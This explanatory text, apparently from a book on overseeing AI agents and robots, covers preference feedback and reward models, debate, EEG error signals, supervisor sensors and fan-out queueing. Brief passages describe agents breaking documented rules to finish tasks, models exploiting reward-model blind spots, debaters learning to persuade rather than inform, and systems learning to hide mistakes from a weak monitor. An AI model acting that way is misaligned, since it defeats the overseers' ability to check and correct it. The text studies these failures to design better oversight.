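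Two instructions can also conflict. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested agents on tasks they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. Agents with a stronger push to finish broke the rule more often. Violations were less frequent when the user asked questions, but a quiet user had no such effect. A user can at least say in advance that stopping short is acceptable, though this relies on the agent following one more instruction.

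Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing hard limits in software outside the model. For example, a payment tool can block any payment above $5,000 until a manager approves it from his own account. Instructions are still necessary for matters the software can't check, such as what counts as advertising.

### Feedback as evidence of what a person wants

Instructions, corrections and even a press of the stop button all reveal something about the person's wishes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of them as a choice among options, some of which the person never mentions. If *r* is the *reward*, a number for how good she considers the behaviour that an option leads to, the probability that she chooses option c is

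P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

The sum runs over all the options she had. The number β describes how reliably she picks the best one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost never makes a mistake.

| What the person does | What she could have done | What the system can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two results | Chosen the other | The chosen result is probably better |
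| Demonstrates a task | Performed it in any other way | Few other ways are much better |
| Pushes a robot's arm aside | Pushed it differently, or not at all | The adjusted movement is better than the alternatives |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Given another instruction | Routes that avoid the rug are good on average |
| Switches the system off | Let it continue | Stopping is better than what was about to happen |

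Suppose the mail agent considers it equally likely that the user wants all automated mail deleted or only advertising. It is about to delete an invoice, and she stops it. The deletion would be worth 1 to her if she wanted all automated mail gone and −2 if she wanted only advertising gone. Stopping is worth 0 either way. With β = 1, she would stop the agent 27% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so the agent should be 77% sure that she wants only advertising deleted. With β = 3, it should be 95% sure.

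This inference goes wrong if the agent has misunderstood her options. If she stopped it because she needed her laptop for a meeting, the agent would learn something false about invoices. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person can learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. Praise and blame are also easy to misread, because people tend to judge a robot against what they expected of it and may give a fairly good result a bad mark.

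Corrections need similar care, because a person who grabs a robot's arm halfway through a bad movement can only show it an acceptable way to recover. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) therefore treated each correction as better than what the robot had planned, but not necessarily ideal. In 876 corrections from 120 people, the way people corrected the robot was particularly useful for inferring their goal, and the robot's behaviour just before they stepped in was useful for predicting corrections. A method that combined both kinds of information did well at both tasks, even for people whose corrections it had not learned from.

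The system can learn little from the timing of a correction if the person wasn't watching. A mail user who restores the court notice may have left hundreds of earlier deletions uncorrected because she had not opened the log. An agent that took her silence for approval would learn to repeat deletions she never reviewed.

People can also correct a robot in words. In a study for *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people corrected a simulated robot arm and rated the paper's method above the alternatives on all five questions. They saw the right movement beside the robot's, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed the mistake unaided.

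### How comparisons become a reward model

With only two options, the formula above becomes the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Setting β to 1,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

People choose A half the time if A and B have equal rewards, 73% of the time if A's reward is one point higher, and 95% of the time if it is three points higher.

Developers use the formula in reverse, working from choices to scores. They collect many choices between pairs of responses, then train a second model, the *reward model*, to score responses so that those choices are as probable as possible. For each choice, training tries to reduce a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice. If the reward model scores A one point above B and the rater prefers A, the penalty is 0.31. If she prefers B, it is 1.31, and training moves the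 two scores towards each other. The developers then train the main model, by trial and reward, to produce responses that score highly, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. A rater comparing two dangerous responses can say which is less bad but cannot reject both. Developers who need a minimum standard must add absolute scores or a separate rule.

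The second stage of training can also amplify mistakes in the ratings. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that the main model learns to exploit the reward model's blind spots, raising its score without improving its responses.

### What random errors cost

If either response is equally likely to be better, an error-free comparison carries one bit of information. If people choose the wrong one with probability p, it carries

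1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Choices flipped at random | Bits per comparison | Comparisons needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 times |

These multiples assume that the developers use all the information in each choice. Taking a majority vote on each pair is less efficient. When each rater is wrong 25% of the time, a majority of five raters is right on about 90% of pairs, and a majority of nine on about 95%.

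When some ratings are wrong and no extra ones are collected, the reward model gets worse. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average accuracy from 84.3% to 75.7%. A random label is right about half the time, so roughly a quarter of all the labels were wrong. In a larger simulation, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) flipped 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons. Learning still followed the same general trend, though less closely, and the theory predicts that more comparisons are needed before the trend appears when labels are noisy.

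Agreement between raters gives some idea of how noisy real ratings are. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts. If every pair had a right answer and the experts erred independently, each expert would be wrong about 17% of the time, and developers would need three times as many comparisons as with perfect raters. *ReFigBench* (2026) found agreement of only 59.1% on 154 pairs of reconstructed scientific figures.

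People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much" better, and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. The researchers kept only the stronger preferences for testing models, which is a simple way to reduce noise if there are enough ratings to discard some.

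Pan and colleagues used software to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of them, depending on the dataset. If 47.8% of the comparisons in a dataset were really mislabeled, each would carry about a thousandth of a bit of information and the dataset would be almost useless. But the software may well have flagged many choices on which reasonable people differ.

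### When raters share a bias

Extra ratings don't help if raters tend to make the same mistake. Suppose they compare two tidied mailboxes by glancing at the inbox, and one looks tidier because the agent has deleted the court notice. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing that mailbox, a majority of 11 raters chooses it 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 chooses it 98% of the time. The reward model then learns to score deleting court notices highly.

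Developers can detect this problem by including some pairs for which they already know the right answer and looking for mistakes that many raters make. Measuring agreement won't reveal it, because a shared bias makes raters agree more. To correct it, developers have to change what the raters see, for example by listing the deleted messages, or find raters who don't share the bias.

Some disagreement reflects different preferences rather than error. For example, 60% of users might want old newsletters archived and 40% might want them deleted. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that fitting a Bradley-Terry model usually treats such differences as noise around a single true preference. According to earlier research cited in *Hidden Consensus* (2026), majority voting can under-represent some social groups, and models trained on the result can inherit the bias. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025)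 found that reward models also match human ratings less closely where people disagree. The mail agent should ask its user what she wants done with newsletters.

### Which kind of feedback teaches best

Comparisons are popular because people find them easier than giving scores, and they seem slightly more consistent. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged the aesthetic quality of images. Their agreement on the same 612 pairs was 0.373 when they compared images directly and 0.306 when the researchers derived the comparisons from scores. Neither figure is high, since 1 would be perfect agreement.

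*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The six were scores, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a value for a whole group of similar situations) and comparisons between descriptions. Both kinds of description generally gave the best results, though demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. Other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, the rewards learned from scores and comparisons moved further from the true ones than those learned from descriptions.

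However, a program generated all this feedback from the true reward, so the experiment can't show how well people would do. A person may find it hard to put a value on "situations like these", and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are difficult to collect in practice.

A reward model that matched the true reward closely did not necessarily produce a better agent. In one environment, a simulated humanoid trained on a reward that matched the true one poorly performed almost as well as an expert. Developers should therefore test the trained agent as well as the reward model.

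The best kind of feedback also changes as the system learns. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that the robot learned most from demonstrations at first, when it had little information about the goal, and more from comparisons later. A person training the mail agent would therefore sort some messages by hand, then choose between alternative ways of handling the doubtful ones. In laboratories, a computer can also decode a rating from a person's brain signals.

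### Work that is too hard for the rater

A rater who can't tell a correct proof from a subtly wrong one will reward whichever looks better. *Assisted evaluation* uses AI systems to narrow or clarify the question for her, but she still makes the decision.

In *critique*, a model points out possible faults. If it tells the mail user that message 600 comes from a court, she can open that one message instead of all 4,000. Critique doesn't help her find faults the model misses, and she also has to check any faults it invents.

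*Decomposition* splits the work into parts that a person can check separately, but small errors add up. If a report has 20 parts and people judge each correctly 98% of the time, they judge all 20 correctly only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). They may also miss a fault between the parts, such as two sections that use different definitions.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The researchers hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute, so the judge could reach the right answer without being able to find it alone.

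Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technical developments. In the main debate condition, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition, one AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

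The rise after debate looks more impressive than the final accuracy. After debate, 53 of 92 people answered correctly, compared with 39 of 80 after advice, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. With 92 people, the true accuracy after debate could be from about 47% to 68%, so these judges may have done little better than guessing. Part of the rise came from a low starting point, because the researchers deliberately recruited about half the participants for holding a false belief about the topic.

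Carro and colleagues got better results by pooling individual verdicts and giving confident judges more weight, which raised the share of groups that were right from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve the results (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it). A designer with several raters should therefore collect their verdicts separately.

AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. More diverse panels reversed this pattern, but the change was not statistically reliable for panels of three.

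One objection is that an adviser who must argue for the wrong answer half the time is too weak a baseline, because most people would simply ask a good model what it thinks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used that as its baseline, and in two studies none of the more elaborate methods gave human judges an overall advantage over it. According to the paper, no published test with human judges and a modern leading model was known to have shown such an advantage. This baseline is fair for everyday questions, where the model is usually right, but less useful for deciding whether to trust a model that may be trying to mislead.

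Earlier results reviewed by Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without such an advantage it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debate can also supply ratings for training. In one recent study, models trained this way exploited flaws in the reward less than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. But models trained to win over a judge can learn to persuade instead of inform.

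The help may also weaken when people need it most. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger, although debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and system. Developers can look for this decline with *sandwiching*, in which non-experts use the assistance on questions that experts can already answer. If the non-experts' accuracy falls when the test uses a stronger model, their ratings are unlikely to be reliable on questions that the experts can't answer either.

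## Reading brain and body signals

People give ratings, corrections and stop commands deliberately, but sensors can also pick up their involuntary reactions. For oversight, the best-known of these is the *error-related potential*, the brain's electrical response to a perceived error. Researchers used it to correct a robot in 2017, and MIT News reported the hope that this approach would make factory robots and driverless cars easier to supervise.

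### From the scalp to a command

Suppose a woman is watching a robot arm sort cans into two boxes, and the arm starts towards the wrong one. Once she recognises the mistake, the voltage on her scalp dips and then rises. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, place the dip 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and the rise at 200 to 500 milliseconds. She needs no training to produce this response, and its shape is similar from person to person.

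*Electroencephalography* (EEG) records these voltages through a cap of electrodes. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, but each electrode picks up the combined activity of many brain cells, along with blinks and muscle movements. The dip and rise stand out when researchers average the recordings of a couple of hundred mistakes. They are harder to detect in a single recording, which is all a robot has when it is about to drop a can in the wrong box.

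The computer therefore has to clean the signal first. Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, kept only frequencies between 1 and 40 Hz and extracted the 0.8 seconds of signal after each robot action. A classifier trained on earlier recordings of brain responses to right and wrong actions then predicted whether the person had seen an error.

The 0.8-second window has to start at the right moment. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues timed the start with a switch under the robot's arm that opened as soon as the arm left the table, because a software signal would have been less precise. Timing is harder with software agents. The mail agent in the earlier examples deletes two messages a second, so a 0.8-second window could cover two deletions, and the computer couldn't identify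 which one had bothered the user.

An error signal can stop the robot or, if there are only two boxes, send its arm to the other one. It can also become a training reward, for example −1 after an error signal and +1 otherwise.

### Correcting a robot as it moves

In the 2017 experiment, each participant sat half a metre from a humanoid robot called Baxter. A light showed which of two targets was correct. The robot ignored the light and chose at random, with a 70% chance of being right, then moved its arm sideways to reveal its choice. If the computer detected an error signal, the robot switched to the other target and its screen showed an embarrassed face.

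Twelve people took part, and only one had used EEG before. Seven just watched while the computer recorded their signals without acting on them. The other five corrected the robot live, though the published results leave out one who was meditating. The classifier trained on only 50 trials from each person before it began making live decisions.

In a task like this, the robot's final accuracy depends entirely on the decoder (the software that reads the brain signal). Suppose the decoder is right 80% of the time, whether or not the robot has made a mistake. The robot then ends at the correct target 80% of the time, which is better than the 70% it reached alone. But a robot that was right 95% of the time on its own would also end at 80%, so the same decoder would make it much less accurate.

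When the decoder was wrong, the robot did the opposite of what the participant wanted, which often produced a second error signal. These second signals were often much easier to recognise than the first. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues analysed them only afterwards, but a future system could use them to switch the robot back.

A signal that only means "wrong" is also of little help when there are more than two targets, because the robot still has to guess which of the others is right. In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*, DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues (2018) added two electrodes on the forearm to deal with this. The brain signal flagged the mistake, and the person then scrolled through the targets by gesturing left or right. The later journal version, DelPreto's *Plug-and-play supervisory control using muscle and brain signals*, reports that seven untrained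 people supervised the robot.

MIT announced in 2018 that this supervision raised the robot's share of correct choices from 70% to more than 97%. But people could gesture at any time, with or without an error signal, so the figure doesn't show how much the brain signal contributed. A gesture is also a deliberate command, which a person with a free hand could give with a joystick instead.

### What one signal is worth

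The standard formula for the information in one decision from a brain interface is

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

where B is the number of bits, N is the number of equally likely options and P is the decoder's accuracy. For a yes-or-no signal, N is 2 and the formula is the same as the one for noisy comparisons in the previous section. A decoder that is right 80% of the time yields 0.28 bits per decision, and one that is right 65% of the time yields 0.07.

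The MIT trials ran in nine-minute blocks of 50, so the computer made one decision every 10.8 seconds. At 80% accuracy, that rate would convey about 0.026 bits per second, roughly 1/400 of what an expert typist produces.

The formula also assumes that errors are as common as correct actions. Suppose only 5% of a robot's actions are wrong, and the decoder is 80% accurate on both right and wrong ones. Out of 1,000 actions, it flags 40 of the 50 errors and 190 of the 950 correct actions, so only 17% of the actions it flags are errors. The information per action falls to 0.06 bits. This problem is less visible in laboratory tasks because their robots make so many mistakes. With 30% of choices wrong, as in the live MIT trials, 63% of the choices flagged by the same decoder would be errors.

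Repeated readings make the signal more reliable. The table assumes that a majority vote combines independent readings, that 5% of actions are wrong, and that readings come every 1.5 seconds, which is how often Akinola and colleagues' robot acted.

| Readings | Accuracy of the vote | Error signals that are real | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 17% | 1.5 s |
| 3 | 90% | 31% | 4.5 s |
| 5 | 94% | 46% | 7.5 s |
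| 7 | 97% | 60% | 10.5 s |

After ten seconds, four in ten error signals are still false, and the can is probably in the wrong box. The real gain would be smaller than the gain in the table because the robot has to show the person the same mistake each time, and her second reaction is unlikely to be independent of her first. Poole and Lee also note that frequent errors change the shape of the signal, which probably makes it harder to classify.

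Several people could watch at once, which would save time but cost several salaries. A cheaper option is to use an error signal only to pause the robot and trigger a question to one person about whether something is wrong. That person would then answer 230 questions per 1,000 actions, 190 of them unnecessary.

### Learning from many weak signals

A robot in training can make better use of a poor decoder, because no single signal has to be right. Akinola and colleagues had seven people watch a simulated robot navigate around obstacles to a goal. Each person's live brain signals supplied about 1,000 judgements in 25 minutes. At 65% accuracy, 1,000 judgements carry at most 66 bits of information, less than two short sentences of English.

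That was enough for five of the seven people, whose decoders were right 60% to 67% of the time. The method failed for the other two, whose decoders were right 56% and 57% of the time. The task was also easy, since the goal never moved and the robot always started within the same 20-centimetre square.

The robot first used brain signals to learn roughly which moves people considered wrong. This rough guide directed 80% of its early attempts at the task, and the share fell to zero by halfway through training. The robot also learned from an ordinary reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for collisions, and it came to perform better than the guide. Without the guide, it rarely reached the goal by chance and learned little. The approach therefore suits tasks where a program can recognise success but the robot is unlikely to succeed by chance.

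Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded the brain activity of five people as they watched a program play simple games. The recordings supplied extra rewards for a program learning a maze. With these rewards, training was 2.25 times faster. Collecting judgements on a few games in advance worked better than asking for one at every step of training, and reduced the average number of judgements per person from about 2,070 to 506.

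Xu and colleagues argue that brain signals are better than buttons. They asked online workers to press one key for each right move in a maze and another for each wrong one. With 1.5 seconds between moves, the workers labelled 53% of wrong moves correctly, after the researchers excluded those who answered less than half the time. With half a second between moves, they labelled 22% correctly. In a separate analysis of 12 people, a decoder reading brain signals detected 73% of wrong moves.

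This comparison is biased against buttons. The workers were anonymous and unsupervised, while the people wearing electrodes were in a laboratory study. The workers also had to press a key for every correct move, whereas a supervisor would normally press one only when something went wrong. A fair test would have the same people use both methods.

Poole and Lee describe an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which participants watched two clips of a simulated robot and silently decided which they preferred. The computer then picked a clip at random, and an error signal in the participant's brain activity was taken to mean that they preferred the other one. The decoder was right only 67% of the time, but for most participants, robots trained this way did only slightly worse than robots trained on deliberate choices.

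The two robot-arm studies of 2025 had no live participants. Both trained a simulated arm to move an object past obstacles by replaying public recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), the arm trained with the recordings succeeded 39% of the time late in training. It succeeded 54% of the time with a detailed reward that the researchers had designed by hand, and never with a simple reward for finishing the task.

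The second study, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), varied how much the brain signal counted towards the reward. The arm succeeded 22% of the time with no brain signal, 37% at a weight of 0.3, and only 14% at a weight of 0.5. It had the fewest collisions at the highest weight, probably because it had become too cautious to finish the task. Results varied so much between runs that the exact best weight is uncertain.

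The brain signals in these studies were recorded years earlier, so they weren't reactions to the simulated arm. Something other than the person had to match each recording to a right or wrong movement before the arm could learn from it. The studies therefore show that a robot can learn from a reward as noisy as a brain signal, but not that the brain signals of people watching this arm would have provided such a reward.

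### Errors that nobody notices

All these experiments used mistakes that people could see at once, such as an arm moving to the wrong side or a game piece moving away from its goal. An error-related potential can occur only if the person's brain registers an error. If the mail user sees that the agent has deleted a message from a "no-reply" address and finds nothing wrong with that, the electrodes will not detect an error-related potential, even if the message was the court notice.

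The signal may work slightly better than a button because, according to Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, it can appear when a person recognises an error unconsciously. It might therefore catch some errors that she would not report. But Poole and Lee point out that, even with brain signals, she still needs evidence that something is wrong.

Errors of inaction seem harder to detect even when people are paying attention. In Xu and colleagues' maze, the decoder was right 77% of the time when the program made a wrong move and 72% when it wrongly stayed where it was. The difference is modest, but inaction can also make errors hard to time. When a car fails to brake, nothing happens at the moment of the error, so the computer has no cue for when to start the window of signal it analyzes.

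Suppose the supervisor notices half of all errors, and the decoder flags 80% of those. It treats unnoticed errors like correct actions, flagging 20% of each. It therefore detects 50% of all errors, and if 5% of actions are wrong, fewer than 12% of its flags mark actual errors.

Unnoticed errors can also do lasting harm in training if the system treats the absence of an error signal as approval. It is then rewarded for most mistakes that look normal and penalized mainly for those that look odd, so it may learn to make its mistakes less noticeable. Poole and Lee explain that a designer can instead treat the absence of a signal as no feedback. This is safer, but the system learns more slowly.

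A correct action can provoke a reaction too. One part of the brain's response to an event peaks about 300 milliseconds later and is larger when the event is rare. Surprise at a clever but unfamiliar move may therefore sometimes look like a response to an error. A robot trained on such reactions could learn to do what people expect even when something else would serve them better.

### Sensors that check the supervisor

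Other sensors measure whether the supervisor is in a state to notice problems. A camera can follow a driver's head, eyelids and gaze, a steering wheel can detect her hands, and a watch can measure her pulse. EEG can give some indication of tiredness, attention and frustration. None of these signals shows whether the car or the agent is doing the right thing.

Driver monitoring works well against simple inattention. Long before the crash, a camera with an alarm could have caught the operator of the Uber test car looking at her phone. The European Union requires car models approved since July 2024 to warn distracted drivers. But warnings take time to trigger, and a car at 120 km/h travels 100 metres during a three-second delay.

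Monitoring is much worse at detecting the problem in Volvo's test-track experiment, where a camera would have judged almost all the drivers who crashed to be attentive. Pulse is even harder to interpret because it rises with worry or coffee as well as effort. In the study of programmers reviewing an agent's code, neither gaze nor heart measurements reliably showed who had found the defect.

These sensors are therefore better at showing that supervision has lapsed than at showing that it is working. A designer can use them to make a system more cautious, but the system shouldn't take more risks because its supervisor is looking at the screen. For example, a car could slow down when its driver looks away, and a mail agent could stop deleting messages when its user leaves the room.

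### Implants and AI helpers

Implanted electrodes record from inside the skull, where signals are much clearer than on the scalp. Most research trial participants who have them are paralysed and use them to move a cursor or speak. Neuralink, an implant company, reported in 2024 that its first patient had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse.

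Implants can also decode the words a person is trying to say. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), Willett and colleagues reached 62 words per minute with a large vocabulary, but about one word in four was wrong. In 2024 Card and colleagues reported that a man with motor neurone disease could converse at about 32 words per minute with 97.5% of words correct. Those speeds amount to about 5 and 3 bits per second by the estimate used earlier for typing, without correcting for wrong words.

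These rates are hundreds of times higher than the error signal's, and someone who is paralysed could use such an implant to stop a robot or give it instructions. But the implants decode what people are trying to do or say, so, like a keyboard, they carry a correction only after the person has decided to make one.

An AI helper can make up for a weak signal. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Lee, Kao and colleagues gave people who wore scalp electrodes a program that predicted their goal and helped them reach it. With the program, a paralysed participant hit targets with a cursor at 3.9 times his unaided rate. He could also use a robot arm to move blocks to chosen places, which he couldn't do without the program.

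When software helps a person move a cursor with brain or body signals, the two share control, as a driver and an automated steering system do in a car. It can be hard to tell how much the person contributes, because software that guesses well can reach the likely target with very little input. A designer can test this by asking the person to aim for a target the software would not expect. If the cursor still goes to the likely target, the hit rate overstates the person's control.

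### Would a faster link keep people in control?

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink partly because he feared that AI would leave people behind, and he has described its long-term aim as a kind of symbiosis with AI. Computers exchange information far faster than people can type or speak. If typing and speech are the bottleneck, the argument goes, a direct link to the brain would let people keep up with the systems they are meant to control.

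Zheng and Meister reply that the bottleneck is thinking. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, and predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about that rate. They suggest that he could use a telephone instead. The brain may process far more information than it expresses, and better electrodes might reach some of the rest. To help with oversight, that information would have to include judgements about whether an AI system's work is correct, and nobody has shown that a person's brain contains such judgements about work she hasn't examined.

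The time budgets worked out earlier show where a faster link would help. An instant link would still leave the mail user more than two minutes late, because she lost most of her time before she sent the command. The driver was only 0.2 seconds late, so a link that saved him the 0.3 seconds of moving his foot would be just enough.

But a car can't brake on a signal that is often wrong. If a decoder with a 20% false-alarm rate took a reading every 1.5 seconds, the car would brake for no reason about every 7.5 seconds. An implant would have to be far more accurate than the scalp decoders described here, and a separate automatic braking system could react sooner without surgery.

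A brain link can also increase people's dependence on AI. Speech implants use language models to turn uncertain signals into likely sentences, and the AI helper in the 2025 study guessed what people were aiming for. This is harmless when the task is to move a block, but if the same AI system interpreted a supervisor's signals and did the work she was supervising, a mistake about what she wanted could affect both, and the system might misread her attempt to correct it.

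The case for these interfaces is strongest for people who have no other way to exercise control. If a supervisor can already speak and type, a faster link doesn't help her understand what an agent has done, which is usually the harder part of oversight.

### Calibration, consent and privacy

A decoder must be trained before it can detect errors. Akinola and colleagues spent 20 minutes collecting examples from each person and another 5 testing the classifier to get 25 minutes of useful feedback. The examples also needed correct labels, which were available in that experiment because a route-finding program could compute the best move at every step. But a supervisor is most useful where no such program exists.

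One solution is to calibrate the decoder on an easy task and then use it on the real one. Xu and colleagues trained a decoder on one game and used it on another, where it gave a wrong move a higher score than a right one about 81% of the time. Both games were simple and used similar moves, so the result may not carry over to reviewing an AI agent's work.

Brain signals also drift during a session, as the person tires or the electrodes shift. A designer should therefore include some known errors throughout the session and switch to a button if the decoder stops recognising them. The two failures among Akinola and colleagues' seven participants suggest that some people will need the button from the beginning.

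Consent is difficult because the response is involuntary. A person who presses a stop button has chosen to intervene, but someone whose brain signal stops a production line may only have been startled. Her employer should not hold her responsible for a stop she did not choose, or for an error that triggered no brain signal.

The same recording can reveal more than errors. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots*, proposed putting electrodes in factory workers' safety helmets and giving robots access to every worker's mental state through a shared system called the "Consciousness Cloud". A dashboard would show each worker's stress, engagement and excitement in real time, and the researchers suggested that a floor manager could use it. They considered factories especially suitable because employers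 there can make workers wear the equipment.

A worker who could lose her job by refusing monitoring has not freely agreed to it, which is a reason for caution. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer workers' emotions from data about their bodies, except for medical or safety reasons. A headset sold as safety equipment might fall within the exception, even if managers also used it to detect boredom. Colorado and California amended their privacy laws in 2024 to treat neural data as sensitive.

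Oversight needs very little of this data. In the 2017 experiment, the computer that processed the brain signals sent the robot's controller a single bit per trial, indicating whether it had detected an error. An employer could process the signals on a device that the worker controls, delete the raw recording after each decision and let only that bit leave the device.

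## Dividing one person's attention among many systems

Constantly watching one agent can take a person as much time as doing the job herself. She saves time by supervising several at once, but then each gets only part of her attention.

### Fan-out

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can run at once *fan-out*. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich (2003) and gives this formula:

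fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*Neglect time* is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance becomes unacceptable, and *interaction time* is how long the person spends on it each time it needs attention.

Suppose an AI agent works well for 28 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. Its fan-out is 28/2 + 1 = 15, because the supervisor can deal with 14 other agents while the first one works. The fan-out would rise to 29 if the agent could work for 56 minutes, or if its request were clear enough to answer in one minute.

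*FleetScape* (2026) used fan-out to choose fleet sizes for an experiment with drone pilots. In trial runs, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. A manual takeover took about 38 seconds, including five for the pilot to regain awareness of the situation. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could run about seven drones (263/38). The researchers chose fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

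Fan-out depends heavily on the task. In a search-and-rescue exercise, *Plan or not* (2014) measured 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't, so each robot took up 43% and 60% of a person's time, respectively. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes experiments by Olsen and Wood in which adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit, but it also reports tasks with no plateau. Sending one command to a whole group raises fan-out because it spreads the interaction time over many robots.

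The formula treats all robots as identical and leaves out the strain of managing more of them. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people's mental load was higher when more of a swarm's robots were active. A tired supervisor may take longer over each interaction, which lowers the fan-out.

Neglect time is also hard to measure when an agent makes errors without reporting them. The mail agent seems to work well for hours if nobody notices that it is deleting invoices. A designer who counts only the agent's requests for help will therefore overestimate how many agents one person can supervise.

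Finally, fan-out assumes that robots need attention one at a time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated that ten robots learning tasks such as handling a test tube would occupy 9% to 31% of one operator's time. The paper notes that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long robots may wait. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested one operator guiding four robots at once. This cut the operator's maximum time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25, but the system spent an average of 15 seconds waiting for human input, and the robots succeeded slightly less often.

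### When requests form a queue

Suppose each agent sends two requests an hour at random times, and each request takes the supervisor two minutes on average. She can handle 30 an hour. If she takes them in order and their lengths vary widely, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from request to resolution:

average time = 60 / (30 − requests per hour) minutes

The last column of the table compares this with the mail user's time budget of 270 seconds, assuming that each request is an alert about an agent that keeps working.

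| Agents | Requests per hour | Share of her time | Average time to resolution | Resolved too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 33% | 3 min | 22% |
| 10 | 20 | 67% | 6 min | 47% |
| 12 | 24 | 80% | 10 min | 64% |
| 14 | 28 | 93% | 30 min | 86% |
| 15 | 30 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |

Going from 10 agents to 14 adds 40% to her work but makes the average request take five times as long. With 14 agents, she has only four spare minutes an hour to clear any backlog. The fan-out of 15 would leave her no spare time, so the number she can workably oversee is lower.

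Even with no queue, about 11% of cases would take longer than 270 seconds to resolve. An arrangement with a time budget this short needs an automatic stop, no matter how few agents each person oversees.

Agents that pause until they get an answer are safer, and they shorten the queue because they send no new requests while they wait. With 14 such agents, the average falls to about six minutes, although each agent spends nearly a fifth of its time waiting for her to finish with its request.

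Many businesses can accept such delays. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), practitioners described agents that their organisations had put into full or trial use. Of these agents, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. In 15 of 20 case studies, the agent could work in the background while people did something else.

The supervisor can handle urgent requests first. Suppose two of the 28 requests each hour are urgent, and she turns to them as soon as she finishes her current case. Urgent requests then take about four minutes on average, and the others take about 32. This works only if something identifies the urgent ones correctly. An agent that mistakes a court notice for advertising won't mark its request to delete the notice as urgent.

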